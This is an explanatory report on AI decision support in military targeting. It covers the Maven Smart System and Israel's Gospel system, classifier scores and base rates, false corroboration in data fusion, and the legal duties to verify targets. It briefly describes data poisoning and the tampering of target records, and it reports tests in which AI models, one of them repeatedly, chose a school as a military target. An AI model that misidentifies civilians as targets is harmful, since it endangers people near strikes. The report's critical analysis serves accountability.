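# AI in military intelligence and targeting: human judgement, legal compliance and accountability

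## What AI does in military targeting, and how the legal questions differ from security

Military targeting involves choosing what to attack and how, then assessing what the attack achieved. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Much of that work consists of reading reports, watching video and reconciling databases with incompatible formats.

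Armed forces have brought AI into this desk work. AI here mostly means machine learning, which is software that learns from examples to pick out statistical patterns nobody wrote down as rules. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) lists American, Israeli, Ukrainian, Russian and NATO uses. In the systems discussed here, a person still approves the strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, places its duties on the people in this process, and those duties are the same whether an analyst or a model assembled the file.

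### The targeting cycle and where AI enters it

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle because the result of one attack shapes the choice of the next. The US doctrine manual *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides the cycle into six phases. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the effect. Staff often work on several phases at once.

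Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy's artillery from firing. The targeting cycle begins with that objective and guidance on priorities and limits. Analysts then study how the guns are supplied with shells and identify a warehouse that looks like an ammunition store. They create an electronic folder for it containing imagery, its location, a description of how the enemy uses it, and legal notes.

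The folder may now go to the intelligence agencies for vetting, which tests whether the warehouse is what the analysts think it is. Under the US manual, vetting is optional, and commanders are to reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. Next, a board validates the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when troops may use force). Without vetting, a target can reach the board before any outside agency has tested its description. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites.

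After the commander approves a prioritised list, planners work out which weapons would disable the warehouse and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Commanders assign a unit, which plans and carries out the attack. Analysts then assess the damage, which may put the warehouse back on the list. Targets that turn up at short notice go through the same steps more quickly, usually within the current 24 hours. The manual calls this dynamic targeting and requires the same diligence, but allows the folder to hold less detail.

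AI is used least in choosing objectives. Blanchard and Bruun regard that use as still largely an aspiration, though AI-assisted wargames may influence a commander's thinking. AI is used much more in target development. Computer-vision models take a frame of drone video or a satellite picture and draw a box around an object, with a label such as "truck" that can be wrong. Data fusion software combines that detection with others, such as a radar return and an intercepted radio call from the same spot, into one entry on a map. Other models propose targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that flag a person because the data on that person's daily routine correlate with the data on people already under suspicion. Somebody then has to decide how much weight to give that similarity.

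Later in the targeting cycle, software ranks the aircraft or launchers that could reach a target, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, draft possible plans. After the strike, AI can help assess the damage. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US system can process damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort all these functions into description, prediction and prescription, while noting that many systems do more than one. Labelling a photograph is description, forecasting where a convoy will be tonight is prediction, and ranking what to hit first is prescription. Prescription leaves the officer who receives the output with the least to decide.

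Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *What is the kill chain* that the main benefit of AI is to shorten each stage without replacing any. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is more worried about how the stages connect. In the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she describes a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, whose outputs feed into one another. If a model mislabels a van as a missile launcher, the error can become a symbol on the fused map, then a row in a ranking, then a sentence in a draft plan. The officer who reads that sentence is several steps removed from the original image. Both descriptions can be true, since speeding up the chain also speeds up the spread of errors.

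### Project Maven, from 2017 to the Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. By 2019 the footage from the Middle East came to over 4 million hours. At first the project aimed only to train computer-vision models to find objects in the video. Thousands of people labelled the training data, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. Google supplied expertise until 2018, when its employees protested and it let the contract lapse. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main industrial partner.

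The models went into use quickly, reaching Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha in Syria. Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it.

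The name Maven now covers both Project Maven, the wider programme that includes the recognition models, and the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform on which US forces fuse intelligence and manage targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives the fullest public account of the platform, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Possible targets appear on the screen in yellow boxes and, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, blue boxes mark no-strike zones. In one interface, a user can select a detection, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff previously moved the same information by hand between eight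 or nine systems.

CSIS argues that the platform speeds up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is a large gain in output per person, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correctly labelled.

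Central Command relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that the software found potential targets and that humans double-checked them. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that, three months later, the company won a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users in five regional and functional commands. Late that year, Palantir added a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and has turned to other suppliers.

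The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 made Maven a routine tool. According to CSIS, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon officials who put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They also said that Maven had over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January. On 9 March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a permanent acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (DefenseScoop, 2026) gives the deadline as 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that the Marine Corps opened access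 to all its commands, including the reserves, in October. NATO bought its own version in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, although TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO* notes that Germany and France have not adopted it for their national forces.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapon systems

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign in Iran, said of the AI tools there that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Maven Smart System is a decision support system if that description is right, which is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a human formally makes. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated.

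Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by how each is involved in a decision to attack. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in advance and in general terms, for example that it may strike any radar of a certain type inside a certain area, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. If it mistakes a civilian object for a radar, harm follows directly unless something intervenes. The user of a decision support system decides about a particular building or person, and a false output does harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. The safeguards for autonomous weapons are therefore mostly limits on time, area and target type, and a way to switch the weapon off. For decision support, they depend on whether the user can challenge a wrong output.

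Some equipment can either leave the decision to fire to an operator or engage targets by itself. The American Patriot air-defence missile can do both, and in its case at least, a switch marks the change between manual and automatic mode.

Israel's Gospel system (*Habsora* in Hebrew) is harder to classify. According to the accounts Blanchard and Bruun rely on, it recommends targets in Gaza from pooled intelligence, a human operator authorises each strike, and the process favours speed, with little to slow the step from recommendation to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that such a system nominates 100 targets and the operator approves 99. If ten nominations were wrong, the operator approved at least nine of them, so the review had almost no effect and the machine's selection was in practice final. Blanchard and Bruun describe a system used this way as a "de facto" autonomous weapon. But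 if only one nomination was wrong and the operator caught it, the same 99 approvals reflect perfect review. Judging the review therefore requires knowing the error rate as well as the approval rate, and having some idea of what the operator looked at before approving.

Israel disputes that its systems work this way. The Israel Defense Forces have called them merely tools for analysts. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says that standing procedures confine AI to the early intelligence-gathering stage, after which analysts corroborate the information and legal advisers review the attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported practice that the software takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can displace human involvement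 in legally significant decisions. The two accounts are partly compatible, because nomination is itself an early stage, and whoever or whatever nominates targets determines which buildings the lawyers are asked about. A written procedure is weak evidence of how well the later checks work in practice.

The distinction is still worth keeping. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that criticisms of one kind of military system often do not apply to another. Concerns about what a weapon will do after launch have little bearing on a tool that sorts satellite pictures. But calling a system "decision support" does not settle whether someone giving hurried approval has meaningful human control, and states still dispute what that standard requires.

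### The law that binds the people in the cycle

IHL regulates how parties fight, whatever their reasons for going to war. Three of its rules apply to every strike. The first, distinction, requires the parties to attack only combatants, civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of shells is a military objective, but it stops being one once the army has moved out and families have moved in.

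The rule of precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

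These rules bind the parties to a conflict, both states and organised armed groups, and through them the commanders, planners and operators who act on their behalf. Individuals can also face prosecution for serious violations. Software has no legal duties, and Blanchard and Bruun record that states agree humans remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. They also find broad agreement that IHL allows people to rely on automated tools when applying these rules, and wide acceptance that this reliance has limits, though it is unsettled where those limits lie.

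The fullest written version of the rules is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57 contain most of the targeting rules. The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but did not ratify it, and Israel never signed, so the treaty bound none of the three in the 2026 war. All three are parties to the 1949 Conventions, but those mainly protect people in an enemy's power, such as prisoners and the wounded, and contain much less on the choice of targets.

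Customary international law fills most of the gap. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they consider it legally required. It binds even states that have not ratified a treaty containing it, except those that persistently objected while it was forming. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists distinction, proportionality and precautions, including the duty to verify targets, among the rules of customary IHL. The US military's law of war manual accepts the three principles, and Israel's Supreme Court applied central parts of the Protocol as custom in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. The disagreements are over details, such as how commanders must treat cases of doubt, and over how much practice is needed to prove a custom. Anyone assessing the legality of an American or Israeli strike therefore often has to establish the customary rule before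 applying it, whereas for a Ukrainian strike they can start from the Protocol's text, because Ukraine has ratified it.

### How the legal questions differ from application security

Application security means protecting software, models and data from tampering, theft and misuse. A security engineer asks whether an intruder could alter a target record or corrupt a model. The legal question is how people chose and checked the target. A system can meet one standard and fail the other, as the warehouse example shows.

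In one hypothetical case, the system is secure and the strike is lawful. Nobody has tampered with the data, the target folder describes an ammunition store, and recent imagery confirms it. The planners choose a weapon and a time that keep the risk to people living nearby low.

A strike can be unlawful even when the system is equally secure. Suppose every access control holds and a site's record is exactly as an analyst entered it eight years ago, but the army has since left and families have moved in. Recent images showing the change are available, but no one opens them. The violation is the failure to verify the target. The false record alone does not establish a violation, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an honest mistake after proper checks is not a breach. Security tools do not help here, because a digital signature can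 prove that nobody has altered a record since its entry, but not that the entry was true or still is. An out-of-date record of this kind is the leading explanation for the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, though Klare notes that any role of AI in the strike remains unclear.

A force can still act lawfully when its targeting system has been compromised. Suppose an intruder replaces the coordinates of an ammunition store with those of a clinic two streets away. An officer checks them against a new image, notices the mismatch and stops the attack. The force has had a serious security failure, but no civilian has been harmed.

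If nobody makes that comparison and the weapon hits the clinic, the system has been compromised and the strike is probably also unlawful, because the attacker had a duty to verify the target even though the intruder is also to blame. If no feasible check would have exposed the deception, the people who ordered the strike might have broken no rule, even if just as many people died.

Security and legal compliance overlap in the duty to take feasible precautions, because what a careful person checks depends partly on what they know about their tools. Blanchard and Bruun count data poisoning, in which an adversary plants corrupt data to skew a model's output, among the documented weaknesses of military AI. If staff have warned a commander that a sensor feed is open to manipulation, and a second source is available, the commander would struggle to show that relying on the feed alone amounted to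 constant care. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further and argues that fielding a system whose behaviour its users do not sufficiently understand rules out compliance. That seems too strong as a general statement, since the duty to take precautions applies to each attack and a second source can make up for a poor tool. The paper argues more persuasively that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. The same reasoning would apply to a force that knows of a security flaw, leaves it unfixed and sends the output to the approving officer without a warning.

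## How sensor data become a target label, and how often the label can be wrong

An officer who sees a yellow box on the Maven screen has to decide how much to rely on the label beside it. The label usually comes from a classifier, a model that sorts images or signals into a fixed list of categories. The classifier also produces a score for each label, which the officer could easily read as the chance that the label is right.

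### From an image to a label with a score

A computer stores each frame of drone video as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each point. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a truck's flat bed behind its cab. To train the classifier, engineers run it on images that people have labelled, and a program adjusts the multipliers slightly whenever the output differs from the human label. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

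For each new image, the last layer produces one number per category, and many classifiers use a standard formula to rescale those numbers so that they add up to 1. If the results are 0.90 for "truck", 0.07 for "missile launcher" and 0.03 for "bus", the software displays "truck" and 0.90. An ambulance would also get one of these three labels, because the scores have to add up to 1 across the categories the engineers chose, which don't include "ambulance".

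Software turns radar returns and radio transmissions into numbers, such as the signal's strength at each frequency over time, and these then go through much the same process. Intercepted speech must first be transcribed and often translated, and a mistake at that stage carries through to the label. Citing an Associated Press investigation, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the US news programme Democracy Now! about a case from Gaza in which a language model translated an Arabic word for a payment as "payload", and people ended up on a target list.

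A correctly labelled object can still be a false positive, meaning something wrongly treated as a target. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the process into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and examines each for false positives. The software's score for "truck" can be high even if somebody has defined the target category too broadly, or if a truck of the right type belongs to the wrong person.

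### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90 per cent chance

Engineers call a classifier calibrated if about 90 per cent of the labels it scores at 0.9 are right, about 60 per cent of those it scores at 0.6, and so on. The rescaling formula does not guarantee this, since it would make the scores add up to 1 even in an untrained model. To check calibration, engineers have to group many detections of known identity by score and count the correct labels in each group. The result holds only for conditions like those in which the detections were made.

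*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, reports a test of an experimental target recognition program, as recounted by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data. A single test of an experimental program does not show how accurate other systems are, but it does show that accuracy can collapse when conditions change while the confidence score stays high, giving no warning to an operator who watches only the score.

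A change in the mix of objects can have a similar effect, even if every image is as clear as before. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on a set of images that is half military and half civilian. On that set, images that score 0.9 show a military object nine times as often as a civilian one. A force then uses the classifier in a town where only 2 per cent of the objects are military, so civilian objects outnumber them 49 to 1. The odds that the label is right fall to 9 to 49, a chance of about 16 per cent, but the screen still shows 0.9 unless somebody corrects for the new mix.

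### Thresholds and base rates

Engineers or users set a score threshold, and the software normally hides detections that fall below it. Lowering the threshold reveals more of the real targets but also more false detections.

The following numbers are illustrative. An area contains 10,000 objects, of which 2 per cent, or 200, are military. At the chosen threshold, the classifier flags 90 per cent of the military objects, or 180, and misses the other 20. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 civilian objects, or 490. Only 27 per cent of the 670 flags are therefore correct.

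The same classifier labelled 9,490 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. Most of its flags were still wrong because civilian objects far outnumbered military ones. The share of military objects in an area is called the base rate. With a base rate of 20 per cent, which might be realistic close to a front line, 82 per cent of the same classifier's flags would be right. A force that tests a model on a battlefield and then uses it over a city should expect a much larger share of its flags to be false, even if the model's error rates for military and civilian objects stay the same.

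Suppose that raising the threshold cuts the classifier's detection rate to 70 per cent and its rate of false flags to 1 per cent. In the original area, 59 per cent of the flags are now right, but the classifier misses 60 military objects instead of 20. Choosing a threshold is therefore partly a judgement about which error is worse, and the engineer who makes it may never meet the commander who has to deal with the consequences.

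The number of errors also grows with the number of targets. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of the targets were wrong in both cases, wrong targets would rise from 50 to 250 a day.

### When a second source adds nothing

A doubtful flag is usually checked against a second source. How much this helps depends on whether the two sources err independently, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Suppose the 670 flagged objects go through a second check as good as the first, and a flag is kept only if both checks agree.

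| Second check (illustrative) | True flags left | False flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Errors independent of the first | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Same mistake on one in five of the false flags, otherwise independent | 162 | about 118 | 58% |
| Merely repeats the first record | 180 | 490 | 27% |

An independent check passes 90 per cent of the 180 true flags and only 5 per cent of the 490 false ones, so the share of correct flags rises steeply. It also rejects 18 real military objects. A small overlap between the two checks' errors removes much of the gain. If something about 98 of the civilian objects misleads both checks, such as a roof that looks like a launcher from above, all 98 false flags pass and greatly outnumber the other false flags that get through. A copy of the first record removes no errors, though it can make the officer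 more confident.

Data fusion can easily produce such false corroboration. For example, an informant might describe a house as a command post. An analyst enters the report in a database, a second database imports the entry, and a language model writes a summary that cites both. The fused picture now has three items pointing to the same house, all based on one person's word. Two image classifiers trained on the same pictures may also make the same mistakes, and a good decoy can mislead several sensors at once.

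The choice of where to look can also link sources. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists sensor availability and enemy deception among the biases that can significantly affect AI outputs. If drones watch one district all day and another for an hour, the first will produce more sightings even if both are equally active. If a model uses the number of sightings to estimate enemy activity, it may then recommend sending more drones to the first district.

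### What disappears in a single map symbol

To spot a copied source, an analyst needs its provenance, the record of where and when each piece of information originated and what software or people did to it. Merging sources can hide that record. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson describes Maven as a "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that each give an elevation, coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. Suppose one dot combines a radar return that scored 0.6, a photograph from yesterday that scored 0.9 and a database entry from five years ago. A user who sees only "hostile launcher" can't tell that the sources differ in age and strength, or that the classifier's second-highest score was for "crane".

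Software can avoid this loss by keeping the original inputs linked to the symbol. CSIS reports that Maven's users can switch between sensor types on the same map and validate AI-assigned labels. That helps only if the system has stored the origin, date and score of each input and someone takes the time to look at them.

Weak records also make it harder to learn from mistakes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific air strikes. If that is accurate, the military cannot compare the error rates of AI-assisted and other strikes, and any claim that AI has made its targeting more or less accurate lacks the most direct evidence.

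### Accuracy measured in the field

News reports about the war in Iran have repeated accuracy figures for Maven from a February 2024 Bloomberg feature, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). According to Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times describes these figures as Pentagon data, whereas *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* attributes the lowest figure to US officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

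The figures are therefore historical and cover models in use by early 2024. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment made around that time, but it gives no new accuracy figure. The figures also don't show whether the errors were missed targets or false flags. The difference matters because a model that is wrong in 40 per cent of its flags endangers people nearby, whereas missing 40 per cent of tanks hinders the side using it.

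Earlier figures vary just as widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that, a week into combat trials, Maven's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate in identifying people, vehicles and types of building. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that early detections for special operations forces in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures could be right, because they come from different places and may use different measures.

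Terrain accounts for some of the variation. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Retraining can fix some of this. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how American staff gathered new satellite images after the 2022 invasion and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv. The improved models began to find things, but the examples used to retrain them became available only after the war began.

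Camouflage is harder to train for, because the enemy keeps changing it. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, but he has a commercial interest in automation.

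Missing data on civilians are a separate problem, and a more dangerous one for people near a target. Armed forces have more reason to collect pictures of tanks and launchers than of water tankers, wedding convoys or farm workers carrying tools. A test set with the same gap will understate how often the model flags such things, so the 5 per cent measured in the laboratory in the example above could be 15 per cent in a market town. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns that fighters' misuse of one school bus could lead a system to treat all school buses as targets, and that biased data could lead it to count all civilian men as combatants. These cases are hypothetical, but they follow from the way a classifier generalises from its examples.

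The newest public test, from November 2026, examined general-purpose models, not Maven's own. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that Vals, an AI evaluation company, tested models from eight companies. In nearly 400 simulations meant to resemble Ukraine, the researchers asked models to find military targets in images that contained civilians and civilian infrastructure, and many models regularly selected civilians. Another experiment used real satellite images of southern Iran, including the school at Minab. Asked 32 times to identify military objectives, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times, while OpenAI's models never did. When the researchers used the same images but said it was a game, Claude selected the school 23 times and three OpenAI models selected it 9, 11 and 13 times.

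The test shows that some leading models of late 2026 still make this kind of mistake often. But the runs repeated one scene, so 22 out of 32 is not an error rate for schools in general. The researchers also had no access to the government versions of these models, and they left out human review and legal checks. The test therefore can't update the 60 per cent figure.

No comparable public figure seems to exist for Maven's current models. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that even a good benchmark score would not be enough, because a model that does acceptably in a static test may behave very differently when people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. They want states to test the model together with its data, interface, operators and pace of work. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP),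 draws a similar lesson from driverless cars, where road trials exposed failures that simulation alone could have missed.

### What AI can find that people miss

A classifier can still help analysts decide which objects to look at more closely, although a flag that is right 27 per cent of the time is poor grounds for an attack. In the example with 10,000 objects, the 670 flags include 90 per cent of the military objects. An analyst who checks only the flagged objects does about a fifteenth of the work of checking them all and misses 20 military objects.

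If software doesn't examine a large collection of images, often nobody will. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. People also miss things in the video they do watch. Kraus describes a live American raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

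Language models extend the search to text. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which the company's Mythos Preview model took about 11 minutes to assess simulated social media posts that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. The posts were not fully realistic, and Anthropic presents the results as suggestive. That speed would also let a force scrutinise far more people, most of them civilians, which brings back the problem of low base rates.

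Software can also search for reasons not to attack. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope for software that automatically compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. Public maps and military databases usually come from different sources, so they are less likely to share the same errors. A false alarm takes an analyst some minutes to check, but a correct flag may expose an outdated record like the one suspected at Minab. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* argues more broadly that AI could make target vetting faster and more accurate, and describes a Palantir demonstration of software that analyses several sources together.

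Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence for fewer casualties poor and contested. The argument that Maven saves lives is still plausible, because human analysts make fatal mistakes too. Kraus recounts that an American drone strike, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. A member of the Maven team later asserted that the civilians would have lived if the military had applied AI to its drone feeds sooner, but nobody can test that claim.

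The Pentagon's civilian protection centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, along with an AI assistant. The Pentagon says these tools cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that no outsider has verified the figure and that saving time does not necessarily improve accuracy. It would be more useful to know how many schools, clinics and homes analysts missed with and without the tools.

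## When a label is enough to attack: distinction, doubt and the duty to verify

An officer looking at a labelled target still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to justify an attack. Additional Protocol I defines lawful targets and sets out what an attacker must do when unsure.

### The treaty rules on targets and doubt

Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, and Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few related categories, such as certain militias and resistance movements. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

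Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The contribution can come from the object's nature, location, purpose or use, where "purpose" means intended future use. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

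Article 57(2)(a)(i) also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, is not civilian, and has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals.

The duty to verify governs how hard an attacker must try to identify a target, while the doubt rule governs what the attacker may do if doubt remains. A commander who has made every possible check and still doesn't know whether a house is a command post has complied with Article 57, but may not bomb the house. Attacking after skipping an easy check breaches Article 57, even if the target turns out to be a command post and no civilians are harmed.

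Verification also has to cover a target's identity and location, because a careful legal case for choosing a target may not protect civilians if forces then misidentify it. In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. Wolf uses the case to argue that the duty applies at every stage where an error could put civilians under attack, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to locating one member of a group.

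Customary law is clearer on verification than on doubt. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is likely to be customary both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. In its study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found little state practice on doubt about whether a person is a civilian in wars with armed groups. It concluded that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are sufficient indications to justify an attack, and cannot attack people just because they look suspicious. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

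The US Department of Defense has moved closer to the Protocol. The 2015 edition of its *Law of War Manual* said that customary international law contained no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The attacker therefore needs a positive reason to attack, as under the Protocol, but the manual doesn't specify how strong the indication must be.

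### What "feasible" and "reasonable" require

Because "feasible" covers military as well as humanitarian considerations, states may consider whether a check could slow an operation, expose troops to danger or let a real target escape. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs those military disadvantages.

Suppose a slower version of a targeting model would halve its false positives. If 200 of every 1,000 people the original model proposes are civilians, the slower version spares 100 civilians from a wrong label, but if only 10 are civilians, it spares 5. The law might therefore require the slower version in the first case and not in the second, even though the delay is the same. A force that has never measured its error rate cannot make this comparison, so Wolf treats measuring that rate as itself a precaution.

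The risk in his reading is that a commander who values speed highly could call almost any check infeasible. The reading has a limit, though, because neither the ban on deliberately attacking civilians nor the presumption of civilian status has an exception for military disadvantage.

Courts judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because the Soviet threat had looked real to him, even though it never materialized. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to attacks on people in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, holding that nobody may attack a person when it would be unreasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

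Ignorance doesn't excuse a commander if a competent staff would have removed it. In a passage Wolf quotes, the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the same tribunal's prosecutor said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use the technical means available to identify targets. Under these duties, a commander who relies on AI should know what the score measures and how often tests found it wrong.

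### How certain an attacker must be

No treaty sets a percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a target is legitimate. American rules of engagement have used "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate, while a 2013 presidential policy on strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity and placed a heavy burden on the attacking army. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities requires the certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances, rather than the standard used in criminal trials.

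The main dispute is whether the standard of certainty should fall as the stakes rise. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that the certainty required depends on context. A soldier with two seconds to react to a car speeding at a checkpoint can't be held to the standard of a staff that has watched a house for a week. This argument is hard to deny when the pressure comes from an immediate threat, but much less convincing when it comes from the target's value, because Article 50(1) makes no exception for people who would be important if they turned out to be fighters. Requiring less certainty for more valuable targets would give the weakest protection to civilians whom analysts mistake for senior commanders.

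The best argument for a numerical threshold is that commanders already accept some risk of error, whether or not they write it down. A figure such as 95 per cent would let lawyers, auditors and courts see what risk the force had accepted. It would also make explicit the choice between flagging more civilians and missing more real targets.

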